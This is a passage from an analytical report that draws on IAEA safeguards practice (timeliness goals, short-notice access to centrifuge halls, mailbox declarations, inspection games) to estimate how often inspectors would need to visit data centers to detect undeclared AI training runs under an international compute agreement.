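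The IAEA's 2022 glossary no longer defines timeliness goals, but the agency still invoked one in July 2025, after Israeli and American attacks on Iranian nuclear sites had interrupted inspections. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), the agency reminded Iran that the goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium was one month and that verification was already overdue.

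Before the attacks, Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, or roughly ten significant quantities. The uranium was in a gas compound, for which the conversion time is one to three weeks once a state has enough uranium-235 and everything else is ready. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) shows that in June 2026, almost a year after the attacks, inspectors still could not establish where the material was. They had just visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant on a "regular quarterly" schedule, which fits the three-month goal for irradiated fuel. Timeliness goals define when other governments' assurance expires, but they do not give inspectors access to a site.

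Current practice therefore combines fixed goals with targets for individual states. Outsiders struggle to judge how well it works. Heinonen notes that minimum timeliness goals still applied to facilities under the newer system, but by 2015 the IAEA's annual implementation report no longer showed how often inspectors met them.

### Applying the method to AI

An agreement on AI could follow the same steps. The values below come from the earlier example of about 2,070 H100s.

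| Nuclear safeguards | Closest equivalent for AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Significant quantity | Compute threshold | 10^24 FLOP |
| Conversion time | Time to completion | 19 days |
| Conversion time for nearly weapon-usable material | Time to completion when starting from an existing model | 6 days |
| Detection time | Time from the first undeclared accelerator to its discovery | Up to 21 days if a visit is to catch it |
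| Timeliness goal | Target time for detection, which sets how often inspectors visit | No agreed value |

The 19-day run falls in the same range as the time needed to convert plutonium compounds into weapon components, and further training of an existing model takes slightly less time than converting plutonium metal. The IAEA aims to detect diversion of either form of plutonium within one month. Copying that goal for data centers would be a mistake because the evidence behaves differently there.

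Inspectors who arrive three weeks after a state has made diverted plutonium into weapon components can still find a gap in the inventory, unless the state has borrowed material to fill it. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) quotes an older explanation that it would be unrealistic to expect inspectors to catch an operator "red-handed". Inspectors look for anomalies that a diversion leaves behind, so late detection can still support deterrence in the nuclear case. A reversible modification to a compute facility may leave no anomaly in the hardware once it is undone, so exposure time matters more for AI inspections than conversion time does for nuclear ones. The nearest nuclear parallel is the temporary misuse of an enrichment plant, which the IAEA tries to deter with short-notice access.

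The compute threshold is also a less stable measure than the significant quantity. Experts disagree about how much plutonium a bomb requires, but the physics does not change from year to year. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms make training three times more efficient each year. At that rate, a run of 10^24 FLOP five years from now could produce a model that would take about 2.4×10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If plutonium requirements shrank equally fast, the significant quantity would drop from 8 kg to 33 grams in those five years. An agreement would have to lower its threshold repeatedly or allow more capable models each year.

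Computation also leaves no material to measure. Inspectors can measure the plutonium in a store at the end of a year, but counting accelerators does not show how they were used. The quantity component would need records of chip-hours, which would bring back the problem Cochran raised about large plants. A data center with 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in two weeks by using about 2% of them, so records accurate to within 5% could miss the entire run.

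Existing models resemble nuclear material that a state has already partly processed. In Cochran's calculations, starting with reactor fuel enriched to 4% instead of natural uranium cuts the work of making a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium by two-thirds, if the plant extracts the uranium-235 equally thoroughly in both cases. Starting with an existing model can reduce the work by more. The further training in the earlier example needed about 8% of the chip-hours of the 10^24 FLOP run, though it would not necessarily produce an equally capable model.

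The IAEA can set different intervals because most facilities do not have separated plutonium. Data center inspectors would have to assume that almost any operator could start from a capable model, because developers have published the weights of many models. Inspectors would probably do better to decide how often to visit a data center based on its size, its spare power and the number of unregistered chips the operator could obtain.

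The IAEA's assumption that everything else is ready also works well for compute facilities. Inspectors would have to assume that the violator has a tested stock of accelerators, a trained crew and a working recipe. They could relax this assumption for a state whose chip register had proved complete over several years, much as the IAEA does for states with a good record. But they would need to review that judgment often, because a few truckloads of smuggled accelerators could supply the 19-day run, whereas a crude reprocessing plant takes four to six months to build, according to an Oak Ridge study cited by Cochran.

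## Unannounced access to uranium enrichment plants

Inspectors of uranium enrichment plants have long had to guard against temporary changes. A plant that makes fuel for power reactors usually enriches uranium to no more than about 5% uranium-235, while weapon-grade uranium contains about 90%. The same machines can produce both, so an operator could rearrange the pipes between them, make weapon-grade uranium for a few weeks, and restore the original layout before the next scheduled visit.

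### Why centrifuge plants can change over quickly

A gas centrifuge spins uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the slightly lighter molecules, which contain uranium-235, collect near the center. One centrifuge separates the isotopes only a little, so operators connect hundreds or thousands in a cascade that enriches the gas step by step. The final enrichment depends partly on how the pipes connect the cascades.

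Centrifuge plants can switch to highly enriched uranium far faster than older gaseous diffusion plants because they contain very little uranium at any moment and the flow settles quickly after a change (Boyer, 2014, *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*). *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Goldston, Walker and Glaser, 2016) estimates that rearranged cascades would take much less time to settle than technicians would need to finish the new pipework. The operator also has the head start that Cochran calculated for uranium already enriched to reactor grade.

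Plumbing causes most of the delay before production at an enrichment plant, while training takes most of the time in the example of 2,070 H100s.

### The Hexapartite Safeguards Project

To check for new pipes, inspectors have to enter the cascade halls, which contain the technology that plant owners most want to hide. This technology is commercially valuable and could help another country build centrifuges for weapons. *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017) finds that disagreements, particularly about access to sensitive areas, delayed a standard inspection approach for more than a decade.

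The Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) lists its members as the United States, Japan, Australia, the United Kingdom, Germany and the Netherlands, together with the IAEA and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate. Menzel's *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* describes its task as finding effective and credible safeguards that would protect sensitive information and limit the burden on operators.

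One American contribution, *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access* (Gordon, Stewart and colleagues, 1981), considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and procedures for a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio, and narrowed them to ten candidate strategies. Inspectors would need access weekly to monthly if they carried portable instruments into the halls, but might need it only quarterly to annually if monitors were permanently installed. These estimates were preliminary, and the actual frequency would depend on factors such as instrument reliability, delays in getting access and the required probability of detection.

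Gordon and colleagues also looked for ways to keep inspectors out of the halls altogether. One option was for plant employees to carry a video camera to places the inspectors chose. The team rejected this as impracticable because the operator would control the camera and could easily misrepresent its location. Fixed cameras were more promising because inspectors would know their positions and fields of view. A video tour of a data center would have the same weakness as the carried camera, since one row of racks looks much like another.

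On February 4, 1983, the project chose a compromise called limited frequency unannounced access (LFUA). Inspectors may enter the cascade halls at short notice a limited number of times a year, and they do the rest of their work outside the halls. *Gamma techniques for IAEA (International Atomic Energy Agency) safeguards* reports that the members wanted the approach to apply equally to every holder of the technology. Equal treatment presumably made the approach easier to accept, because no company would have to show inspectors more than its competitors did.

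For plants with a capacity of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year (a measure of the effort needed to separate isotopes), the project expected 4 to 12 visits a year inside the halls and 12 to 15 outside them. Boyer and colleagues note that the project did not address operators who secretly feed extra uranium into a plant to make more reactor-grade material than they declare. The IAEA did not seriously address this problem until 2005.

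### What inspectors do in a cascade hall

In the Idaho National Laboratory guide *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*, Durst, McGinnis and colleagues (2009) report that the IAEA typically makes 4 to 14 LFUA visits a year and asks to enter the cascade hall within two hours of notifying the national authorities. Inspectors can begin a visit during an announced inspection elsewhere on the site or arrive when no inspection is scheduled.

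Inside the cascade hall, inspectors look for unreported equipment that could feed uranium into the cascades or withdraw it, and for pipes that connect the cascades in a new way. They compare the hall with reference photographs. Because the photographs are sensitive, they normally stay at the plant in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authorities seal jointly, so neither can open it without the other noticing.

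Inspectors can also measure radiation from the pipes to check the enrichment of the gas inside. The Hexapartite project recommended a go/no-go test, which shows only whether the enrichment is below 20%. The test can rule out highly enriched uranium while revealing little else about how the plant is running.

The last check is swipe sampling, in which inspectors wipe surfaces in the hall and a laboratory examines the wipes for traces of highly enriched uranium. The IAEA has taken such samples in cascade halls since 1996, according to its *International Safeguards in the Design of Enrichment Plants* (2019).

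Operators withhold a good deal from inspectors. Durst and colleagues stress that the IAEA does not need to examine the rotors, bearings or other internal parts of the centrifuges. Operators seldom let inspectors take gas samples from the cascades, and they generally do not allow video cameras in the halls. The IAEA advises designers to plan inspection routes that keep sensitive equipment out of sight while leaving the pipes visible, and to use curtains or covers only where restricting access is not enough.

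Some countries also refuse LFUA visits at night, on weekends or on holidays. Such a rule would make modifications at a data center harder to detect. In the H100 example, six of the 21 days of exposure fall on weekends, so inspectors could arrive on only 15. An operator could also schedule the two days of removal for a weekend.

### Visit frequency and changeover time

Twelve visits a year average one a month, which matches the IAEA's timeliness goal for highly enriched uranium. Four visits a year are too few to match it, and make sense only if misuse would take a long time, instruments cover the gaps between visits, or inspectors can find traces afterward.

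Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues (2010), in *Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues*, argue that the usefulness of visits depends on changeover time. They conclude that unannounced inspections are a workable defense against production of highly enriched uranium only if an operator would need about 20 to 30 days to make one significant quantity. They expect production to take that long only at small plants. For large plants, they recommend instruments that measure all the material passing through, with four to seven unannounced visits a year to collect samples and check the instruments for tampering.

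The large new enrichment plants are bigger than those for which the Hexapartite project suggested its range. *Analysis of the Effectiveness of Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Advanced Safeguards* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) describes 3,000 tonnes of separative work a year as typical of the smaller ones, three times the project's upper figure. The paper also reports that the IAEA still used the project's basic approach in 2010, with some enhancements at large European plants and different arrangements in China, Brazil and Iran.

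The IAEA has since added other measures to LFUA without replacing it. Its 2019 guide describes a full inventory check once a year, along with monthly interim inspections, random inspections several times a year, or both. The agency has also begun to use instruments that measure flow and enrichment in the pipes. According to a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), it has started putting cameras where operators connect uranium cylinders to the plant. Motion triggers nearly all of these cameras, so they produce thousands of files a month for inspectors to review.

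### Sensors for plants too fast for visits

Goldston and colleagues calculated how much highly enriched uranium a large plant could make between visits. Their reference plant has eight identical units with a total capacity of 4,000 tonnes of separative work a year, enough to fuel about 30 large reactors. In their main scenario, the operator reconfigures one unit to make weapon-grade uranium while the other seven keep producing reactor-grade uranium to feed it.

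The plant could then make 12 significant quantities a month as long as it had natural uranium. With ten days' worth of reactor-grade uranium already in stock, it could make 17 a month. Goldston and colleagues think the operator could perhaps reconfigure the unit and produce the first significant quantity within days.

They present these numbers as a rough guide, and the calculation already allows for some of the inefficiency of using cascades for a purpose they were not designed for. Even if the true output were a quarter as large, the plant could make about four significant quantities in a month, the time the IAEA allows itself to detect one. Walker and Goldston (2017), in *Timely Verification at Large-Scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, simulated misuse both while the cascades were settling and once they were running steadily, and again found timely detection difficult at large modern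 plants.

Their remedy is a set of instruments that work without an inspector present. Earlier researchers had proposed enrichment monitors on each unit's pipes, continuous readings from the scales that weigh the uranium cylinders, and automatic stations to check cylinders entering and leaving the plant. The reference plant would need 24 enrichment monitors, three for each unit. If the operator took a unit out of normal production, the instruments would show that its usual flow had stopped. But the IAEA would share the scales with the operator, so Goldston and colleagues also want flow meters under the agency's own seal.

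An operator could defeat all of these instruments by telling the IAEA that a unit was offline for maintenance. The flow would then stop for a declared reason, and technicians would have an excuse to work on the pipes. Inspectors could visit each time, but that would be burdensome at a new plant or one that often shuts units down for preventive maintenance.

Goldston and colleagues therefore suggest ways to detect the pipework itself. Electronic seals could report when someone opens an important connection. Lasers could detect hydrogen fluoride, a gas that forms when uranium hexafluoride escapes from an opened pipe and meets moist air. Cameras could run software that reports a change in the pipes without sending any pictures. The most speculative suggestion is a robot that patrols the hall with a neutron detector, looking for hidden cylinders of highly enriched uranium.

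To protect the operator's secrets, each instrument would send only two bits, perhaps every six hours. The bits would show whether the instrument was working and whether it had detected anything that needed a human check. The 24 enrichment monitors would together send 192 bits a day, about as much data as 24 letters of text. Warnings from several independent instruments would justify an LFUA visit, and inspectors stationed nearby could arrive promptly. If the operator kept them out, the head of the IAEA could call a meeting of its governing board within hours.

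The plan depends on instruments that almost never raise a false alarm, because frequent emergency visits would disrupt the plant and damage the IAEA's credibility. Inspectors already have to review thousands of camera files, which suggests that such a low false-alarm rate will be hard to achieve. Inspectors who receive only short messages also have to trust the instruments that send them. Boyer and colleagues point out that a similar scheme, which uses colored status lights, would not give inspectors the data to confirm that the equipment had done its checks. They also write that developers had tried for years without success to build a flow meter that works from outside the pipe.

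### Mailbox declarations and random inspections

Random inspections help only if the operator cannot change its account of the plant once it learns that inspectors are coming. With mailbox declarations, the operator records the state of its plant every day in a tamper-resistant computer, the mailbox, before it knows whether there will be an inspection. Inspectors arrive on a random date, open the mailbox and compare that day's entries with the cylinders on site.

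Two researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory proposed combining mailboxes with short-notice random inspections in 1984, and some fuel factories later adopted mailbox declarations. For the system to work, the operator must also keep each cylinder on site for an agreed time after declaring it. Otherwise, the operator could falsify an entry and ship the cylinder before anyone could check it.

How long the operator must hold cylinders depends on how often inspectors come. Boyer and colleagues calculated that a plant with a capacity of 1,000 tonnes would need a holding time of 32 days with six random inspections a year, and 11 days with 18. They favor 10 to 14 inspections a year, which would require holding times of 14 to 20 days. These visits would replace the scheduled monthly ones, and inspectors could enter the cascade halls during some of them.

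The same paper also proposes using the mailbox to detect secret production. The operator would record in near real time which cylinders it connects to the plant and where. Inspectors would then look for connected cylinders that the operator had not recorded. The operator might disconnect these between the notice and the inspectors' arrival, so the IAEA could switch on cameras at the connection points as soon as it announced the visit.

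In one example, the operator has understated the plant's capacity by 20% and uses the undeclared capacity to make extra reactor-grade uranium. Making one significant quantity would take 19 days. Boyer and colleagues calculate that 13 random inspections a year would give the IAEA a 50% chance of arriving during those days. Durst and colleagues reported in 2009 that the IAEA was making only three to six short-notice random inspections a year at the plants that had them. By coincidence, the run on 2,070 H100s would also take 19 days to complete.

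### What carries over to data centers

The two-hour rule should work well for ordinary servers. If each server takes a pair of workers half an hour, an operator would need 65 pairs to clear 260 servers in two hours. Newer hardware would be easier to hide, since the equivalent Rubin chips would fill only about seven racks. Cameras that start recording when inspectors give notice would also help, if they covered the racks and the loading dock.

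The compromise over secrecy may be easier to reach for compute facilities than it was for centrifuge plants, because inspectors would need to see racks, cables and serial numbers but not a model's weights or a customer's data. Jointly sealed photographs of the cabling could help them notice if an operator had rewired small groups of chips into one large cluster. Operators could also make mailbox declarations of their accelerators, committing to an inventory before they learned of a visit.

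Maintenance would be at least as good an excuse at a data center, because accelerators fail often. An agreement would have to specify how much equipment an operator could take offline before inspectors came to look.

Speed is a more serious problem. If the threshold of 20 to 30 days applies to data centers, unannounced visits would barely work against the 21-day example. They would work poorly against further training of an existing model, which exposes the hardware for only about eight days. An operator that rewired 10,000 declared H100s into one cluster could reach 10^24 FLOP in three days, plus the time to change the cables. Large data centers would therefore probably need continuous monitoring, for the same reason that large enrichment plants do.

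Inspectors who miss a modification at an enrichment plant may still find traces of it later, a second chance that data center inspectors would lack. Opening the pipes inevitably releases some uranium hexafluoride, which reacts with moisture in the air and leaves particles of another uranium compound on nearby surfaces. Uranium also collects in crevices and low points inside the equipment. An operator who has made weapon-grade uranium and then restored the pipes must still remove every trace of the material, because a swipe sample taken weeks later may detect any that remains.

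Particles that escape when technicians first open the pipes are no more enriched than the plant's normal product, so finding them in a swipe sample is not evidence of misuse. The hydrogen fluoride that forms at the same time is quicker and easier to detect. Boyer warns that inspectors must avoid contaminating their samples and must know what earlier work at the site could have left behind. Even so, an operator cannot be sure that a late visit will find nothing, which helps explain how as few as four visits a year to a cascade hall could deter misuse.

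A server does not shed particles that show what it computed. Removing it may leave scratches on a rack or gaps in the dust, but an ordinary repair can leave the same marks. A removed accelerator leaves no known physical trace as reliable as enriched uranium on a swipe. Inspectors who reached the data center on day 22 of the example would have to rely on the operator's records or data from monitoring equipment.

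## How visit schedules affect the chance of detection

A change that the operator has undone leaves little evidence, so inspectors who check only the hardware have to arrive during the exposure time. In the example of 2,070 H100s, the exposure time is 21 days, 19 of which pass before training ends. The chance of arriving in time depends on how often inspectors visit, and even more on what the operator knows about when they will visit.

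### Visits on known dates

An operator who knows the dates can install the accelerators just after one visit and remove them before the next. The chance of detection is then zero whenever the exposure time is shorter than the interval between visits. With monthly visits, the 21-day example leaves about nine days to spare.

Visits every two weeks would catch a continuous 21-day modification, but the operator could split the run into the four 10.5-day sessions described earlier, each of which would fit between two visits. If visits were ten days apart, the operator would need five sessions. Of these schedules, only weekly visits would leave no time to train, because each session includes seven days of handling. A faster crew could still fit some training between weekly visits.

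Known dates also let a state move equipment between sites ahead of the inspectors. Sanborn, in the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management* (2015), gives an example of two nuclear plants, one with its inventory checked in April and the other in September. The state diverts uranium from the first plant in January and replaces it in February with material from the second. In June it ships the same amount back. Both inventories appear complete when checked, and the state can repeat the cycle indefinitely. A state could move declared accelerators between data centers in the same way. Sanborn notes that checking both plants at the same time would stop the scheme, so data center inspectors might need to visit several sites in a state on the same day.

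### Even spacing from an unknown starting date

Suppose inspectors come every 30 days but the operator does not know on which day the cycle began. The next visit is then equally likely to fall on any of the next 30 days, and it catches the modification if it falls within the first 21. The chance of detection is

exposure time ÷ interval between visits = 21 ÷ 30 = 70%

and it reaches 100% once the exposure time is as long as the interval.

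No other schedule with the same number of visits has a higher chance of catching an operator who picks a starting date without knowing the visit dates, because this one never places two visits within the same 21 days. But the 70% chance of detection lasts only until the operator learns the dates. An operator who knows the interval can work them out from one visit, and can then reduce the chance of detection to zero by waiting for the inspectors to leave before bringing in any hardware.

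### Visits at random times

Inspectors can remove this advantage by making a visit equally likely on every day of the year, however recently they last came. Let λ be the average number of visits a year, E the exposure time in years, and q the chance that a visit during the exposure time notices the modification. In a short time *h*, the chance of a visit that notices it is λq*h*, so the chance of escaping is 1 − λq*h*. Multiplying the chances of escape over all the short intervals that make up E gives exp(−λqE), and therefore

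chance of detection = 1 − exp(−λqE)

If inspectors always notice the modification when they visit while it is in place (q = 1), four random visits a year would catch the 21-day example 21% of the time. Twelve would catch it 50% of the time, and about 40 would catch it 90% of the time. The 4 to 14 short-notice visits a year that inspectors typically make to centrifuge halls would catch it between 21% and 55% of the time. For a 19-day violation and 13 random inspections a year, the formula gives a 49% chance of detection, close to the 50% that Boyer and colleagues calculated for enrichment plants.

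Twelve random visits have a 50% chance of detecting a modification, compared with 70% for evenly spaced visits, because some of the random visits come close together and leave long gaps elsewhere. But the 50% does not fall as the operator gains experience, because even ten years of watching the inspectors would not help it pick a better day to start the modification.

| Case | Exposure time | 4 visits a year | 12 visits | 40 visits | Visits needed for 90% |
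|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training of an existing model | 8 days | 8% | 23% | 58% | 105 |
| Same capability after a year of algorithmic progress | 12 days | 12% | 33% | 73% | 70 |
| 10^24 FLOP on H100s | 21 days | 21% | 50% | 90% | 40 |
| 10^24 FLOP on B300s at the speed Arcee achieved | 32 days | 30% | 65% | 97% | 26 |
| The 21-day example split into four sessions | 42 days | 37% | 75% | 99% | 20 |

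Splitting the run helps an operator avoid detection when visit dates are known, but makes detection more likely when they are random. In the last row, splitting doubles the total exposure time to 42 days, which raises the chance of detection with 12 random visits a year from 50% to about 75%. An operator who does not know which kind of schedule it faces must therefore choose which risk to take.

Inspectors have 19 days to arrive before training ends, and they need about 44 visits a year for a 90% chance of doing so. Even then, they might arrive on day 18, after a nearly finished checkpoint has been moved off site. For the same chance of arriving before training is half done, they would have 12 days and need about 70 visits a year.

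All these rates are per site, and inspectors often have to divide their visits among many sites. Avenhaus and Krieger (2010), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, a study for the European Commission, describe the rule for European stores of spent nuclear fuel. Each country should have just enough unannounced inspections to give each store at least a 20% chance of one during the year. Germany had 16 stores, so it needed only four inspections a year. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that the IAEA and Euratom did not justify this rule in the joint approach it comes from.

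At that rate, inspectors would have a 1.4% chance of catching a 21-day modification at any one site. The rule is easier to defend for spent fuel, because the casks carry seals and inspectors can still see that a seal was broken when they return months later.

### When a visit misses the modification

The figures so far apply only if inspectors always notice the extra accelerators once on site, but q depends on how much of the building they check. In a data center with 100,000 H100s, the 260 undeclared servers would fill about 2% of the server positions. If inspectors checked 80 positions at random, they would have an 80% chance of reaching at least one undeclared server. Shavit relies on the same principle for chip inspections, in which inspectors need to sample only enough chips to find one from a prohibited run.

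With q = 0.8, the chance of detecting the 21-day example at 12 visits a year falls from 50% to 42%. This assumes that visits are independent, as they would be if inspectors picked new positions every time, but not if the operator had found a room that inspectors never enter. If the 80% is instead the chance that inspectors can find the operator's hiding place at all, more visits would help much less.

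| Random visits a year | q = 1 | q = 0.8, a fresh chance at each visit | 80% chance that the hiding place can be found at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| 12 | 50% | 42% | 40% |
| 40 | 90% | 84% | 72% |
| Needed for 90% | 40 | 50 | Impossible |

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) accounts for a similar problem in estimating how often electricity measurements would reveal a concealed training run. It divides a day's readings into five-minute windows but does not treat them as independent, because the rhythm of the run and the background load stay the same all day. Inspectors who want a 90% chance of detection therefore need to vary what they search as well as when they visit.

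### Notice, visit caps and visible travel

Random inspection dates help inspectors only while the operator cannot tell whether a visit is near, and advance notice is the most direct way for the operator to find out. *Opportunities for Process Monitoring Techniques at Delayed Access Facilities* (Curtis, Schanfein et al., 2013) reports that the IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice of a routine inspection and at least a week's notice of a visit to check a plant's design. The IAEA may also make random inspections without notice, but it agrees with the state on their number and on how much warning each will involve.

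The operator in the example needs two days to remove its servers, so with two days' notice it can save a checkpoint, clear the racks and resume once the inspectors have gone. Each interruption adds a week of handling, but the chance of detection is zero however many visits take place.

With 24 hours' notice, the same crew would have removed about half of the servers. A check of 80 random positions would then find at least one of the remaining servers about 55% of the time, instead of 80%. A crew twice as large would remove all of them. Notice periods should therefore be much shorter than the fastest plausible removal time, which will shrink as hardware becomes easier to unplug.

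Inspectors can be held up at the entrance even after the formal notice period ends. Curtis and colleagues list causes such as a missing government escort, compulsory safety training or guards who do not know the procedure. Some of these are genuine and some may be excuses, but all give the operator more time.

If an agreement caps visits at 12 per calendar year, an operator who counts them would know after the twelfth that nobody could come until January, and could bring in the accelerators the same day. If inspectors draw the dates at random, 49% of years would have no visit in the last 21 days. With a cap of four, that would rise to 79%.

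Spreading visits more evenly can make detection less likely. If inspectors come once in every 30-day month, on a random day, 30% of visits fall within the first nine days. The operator then has at least 21 days without inspections before the month ends. It would almost certainly get such a month within a year.

Travel can also reveal a visit. Inspectors who live abroad need visas and pass through border control, so a government that is helping the operator may know they have landed long before they give formal notice. Two hours' notice at the gate could then give the operator a day or more of actual warning. The operator could also use modifications safely during weeks when no inspectors were in the country, even if the agreement called for random inspection dates.

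Stationing inspectors permanently in the country would reduce this problem. Trips that do not lead to a visit could also help. A cheating operator would have to clear its racks each time inspectors landed, so frequent arrivals would slow the run even if inspectors never discovered it.

### Using a limited number of visits

Mathematicians have studied how to use a fixed number of inspections since the early 1960s. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, Dresher (1962) considered an inspector who could examine only a limited number of events, such as seismic signals under a nuclear test ban. The inspector has fewer inspections than time periods, and the other side counts the inspections and may break the rules in one period.

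The smallest case has two periods and one visit. Assume that a visit always catches a violation in the same period, and that being caught would harm the violator as much as success would benefit it. Inspectors then do better to visit in the first period with probability one-third, and otherwise in the second, than to choose between the periods with equal probability. They favor the second period because an early visit lets a violator who has waited act in the second period with no risk of being caught.

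*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a solution for any number of periods and visits. To apply it to a data center, inspectors can divide the year into 17 blocks of 21 days, with at most one visit in each. If they had 12 visits and chose 12 of the 17 blocks at random, they would leave the last block unvisited in 29% of years, and the operator would know that no visit was coming. Under von Stengel's solution, the chance that they run out of visits early is 1.4%. Inspectors visit the first block with a probability of 49% instead of 71%, then adjust the probability after each block according to how many visits remain.

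Good timing cannot make up for having very few visits. With four visits a year, the inspectors' best strategy still leaves the operator a safe block 57% of the time. If the operator's loss from being caught were four times its gain from success, inspectors could save more of their visits for later, and the figure would fall to 21%.

These results rest on the same assumptions as the two-period case, including that inspectors notice the modification at every visit made while it is in place. They also assume that a violation starts at the beginning of a block and ends at the end of one. A real operator could begin just after the visit in one block and finish partway through the next, so the figures are somewhat too favorable to the inspectors.

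Two features of the solution are useful for reversible modifications. The best inspection probabilities do not depend on whether the operator has already cheated successfully, which data center inspectors would often be unable to know. Inspectors can also publish the probabilities in advance, as long as they keep the outcome of each draw secret. If they commit to the published plan, the operator's best response is to comply while any visits remain.

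### Why nuclear inspectors can sometimes announce their dates

Other inspection games assume that a violation stays visible until someone finds it, and their advice can be the opposite. In the version that Avenhaus and Krieger recommend when inspection agencies cannot agree on a model, the operator sees each visit and tries to remain undetected for as long as possible. If inspectors make *k* interim visits a year and each misses the violation with probability β, the expected time to detection is

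1 year ÷ (*k* + 1 − *k*β)

If two visits were perfect, inspectors would come after four and eight months and could announce both dates. An operator who started a modification right after any visit would still have four months until the next one. Avenhaus and Krieger acknowledge that it may seem surprising for a study of unannounced inspections to end by recommending that inspectors announce them. If there are no false alarms, the same timing is also best when inspectors choose each date only after the previous visit, as Avenhaus and Canty assumed in *Playing for time* (2005).

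This advice depends on a year-end inventory that is certain to reveal any earlier violation, but a count of accelerators would not do that. With the same two announced dates, the 21-day modification would have no chance of detection at the visits or at the end of the year.

Hiding visits from the operator shortens the expected detection time even when violations last. Diamond's *Minimax Policies for Unobservable Inspections* (1982) analyzes an operator who cannot see the visits and so cannot adjust its plans to them. According to Avenhaus and Krieger, one perfect visit a year then gives an expected detection time of about 4.4 months, compared with 6 months if the operator can see the visit. A data center operator will always notice people walking through its halls, so Diamond's assumption would fit only checks made without the operator's knowledge.

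### How much detection deterrence needs

Forty visits a year to every large site would be expensive, and 90% may be more than deterrence requires. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) uses at least 90% for each attempted violation as its benchmark, and Shavit uses the same figure to calculate how many chips to sample. But an operator that compares the likely gains and losses may give up at a much lower figure. It does better to comply if

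chance of detection > gain from success ÷ (gain from success + loss if caught)

where it measures both the gain and the loss against what it would have by complying. If they are equal, the threshold is 50%, which 12 random visits a year just about reach in the 21-day example. At four visits a year, the loss would have to be nearly four times the gain.

Avenhaus and Krieger analyze a case in which inspectors make one visit at one of three possible times, and a violation succeeds unless they find it within a critical period. The chance of detection is one-third, so the operator complies if the loss from being caught is more than twice the gain from succeeding. Gan reaches a similar figure for a secret advance during an AI pause, using the same exponential formula as for random visits. In Gan's example, a 32% chance of detection is enough to deter a country that would gain 0.7 units by cheating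 successfully and lose 1.5 if caught.

Gan's country has up to 12 months to discover the advance, so it needs an average of only 0.38 findings a year for a 32% chance of discovery. For the same chance of detection within 21 days, inspectors would need to make six or seven random visits a year. That is within the range they already manage at centrifuge plants and about a sixth of the number needed for a 90% chance.

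The argument's weakness is that nobody knows the gains and losses. Gan chose illustrative values, and Avenhaus and Krieger write that nuclear inspectors have never estimated theirs. Avenhaus and Krieger prefer to minimize the time to detection, partly for this reason and partly because governments may take weeks or months to respond to a violation. A 50% chance of detection might not deter a state that expected a decisive advantage from one model, or only a mild punishment.

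Gan also points out that at the 32% threshold, 68% of the countries that cheated anyway would succeed. A 32% chance of detection might be acceptable for violations that other states could later reverse or withstand. It would be hard to accept for a training run whose result the violator could copy and keep, because inspectors would have only one chance to catch it.

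## Records that can reveal a modification after it has been undone

Inspectors who arrive on day 22 of the H100 example find no extra hardware, but they might still find a record of it. Suppose the run leaves evidence that survives for L years after the operator removes the accelerators. A visit during that period could then reveal the violation too, and the formula for random visits becomes

chance of detection = 1 − exp(−λq(E + L))

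If the evidence lasts 90 days and inspectors always notice it, four random visits a year would detect the 21-day modification in the example 70% of the time instead of 21%.

Inspectors could even announce their dates if evidence of a modification lasted until the next visit. If an operator installed hardware just after a quarterly visit and removed it 21 days later, the evidence would have to last at least 70 days after the removal. If the evidence lasted a year, annual visits would be enough, and it would hardly matter whether the hardware had been on site for 21 days or eight. Swipe samples similarly let inspectors of enrichment plants detect activity after it has ended.

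With records alone, inspectors learn of the run only after the operator has the weights, which could be eleven months later if visits are annual. Records do not stop a run, though they may deter an operator that fears punishment.

### Chip registries and shipping records

Shavit proposes starting the chip registry at the factories, because a registry compiled by owners lists only the accelerators they choose to report. Efficient training chips must be made at the 14-nanometer scale or finer, and fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could do this in 2023. Monitors would count the chips at these plants and follow them through packaging to their first owner. If any disappeared on the way, the last holder would be responsible. Owners would then report resales and damage, and inspectors would check the registry by asking to see randomly chosen chips.

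No such directory exists, but a national regulator could start one. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) recommends that the United States require a notification whenever a company exports, re-exports or transfers ownership of a controlled AI chip.

Sellers, freight companies and customs offices also create records for their own purposes, so a violator would have to falsify several sets of documents consistently. Investigators can use these records long after a sale. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, has mapped how restricted Nvidia chips reach China through university purchases and transshipment in Southeast Asia. But these documents mostly record sales and border crossings, so a company that trucks 200 servers between its own data centers may produce no invoice or customs form.

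A registry is also useful only if inspectors can reliably check hardware against it. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* notes that owners can send the real chips elsewhere and pass audits by showing replica servers that do not work. A serial number printed on a case is therefore weak evidence that the real chips are inside. Manufacturers often burn a number into the chip itself, and inspectors can read that number electronically.

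### Weight snapshots stored on the chip

A registry shows who owns an accelerator, but not what it computed. Shavit's scheme adds a log of the work.

The chip's firmware (its built-in control software) would briefly pause the computation at random moments and copy the part of the model's weights held on the chip to the operator's own storage. It would also calculate a hash, a short code that in practice only those weights could produce, and save it in memory that only the firmware can write to. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew them could load fake weights just beforehand.

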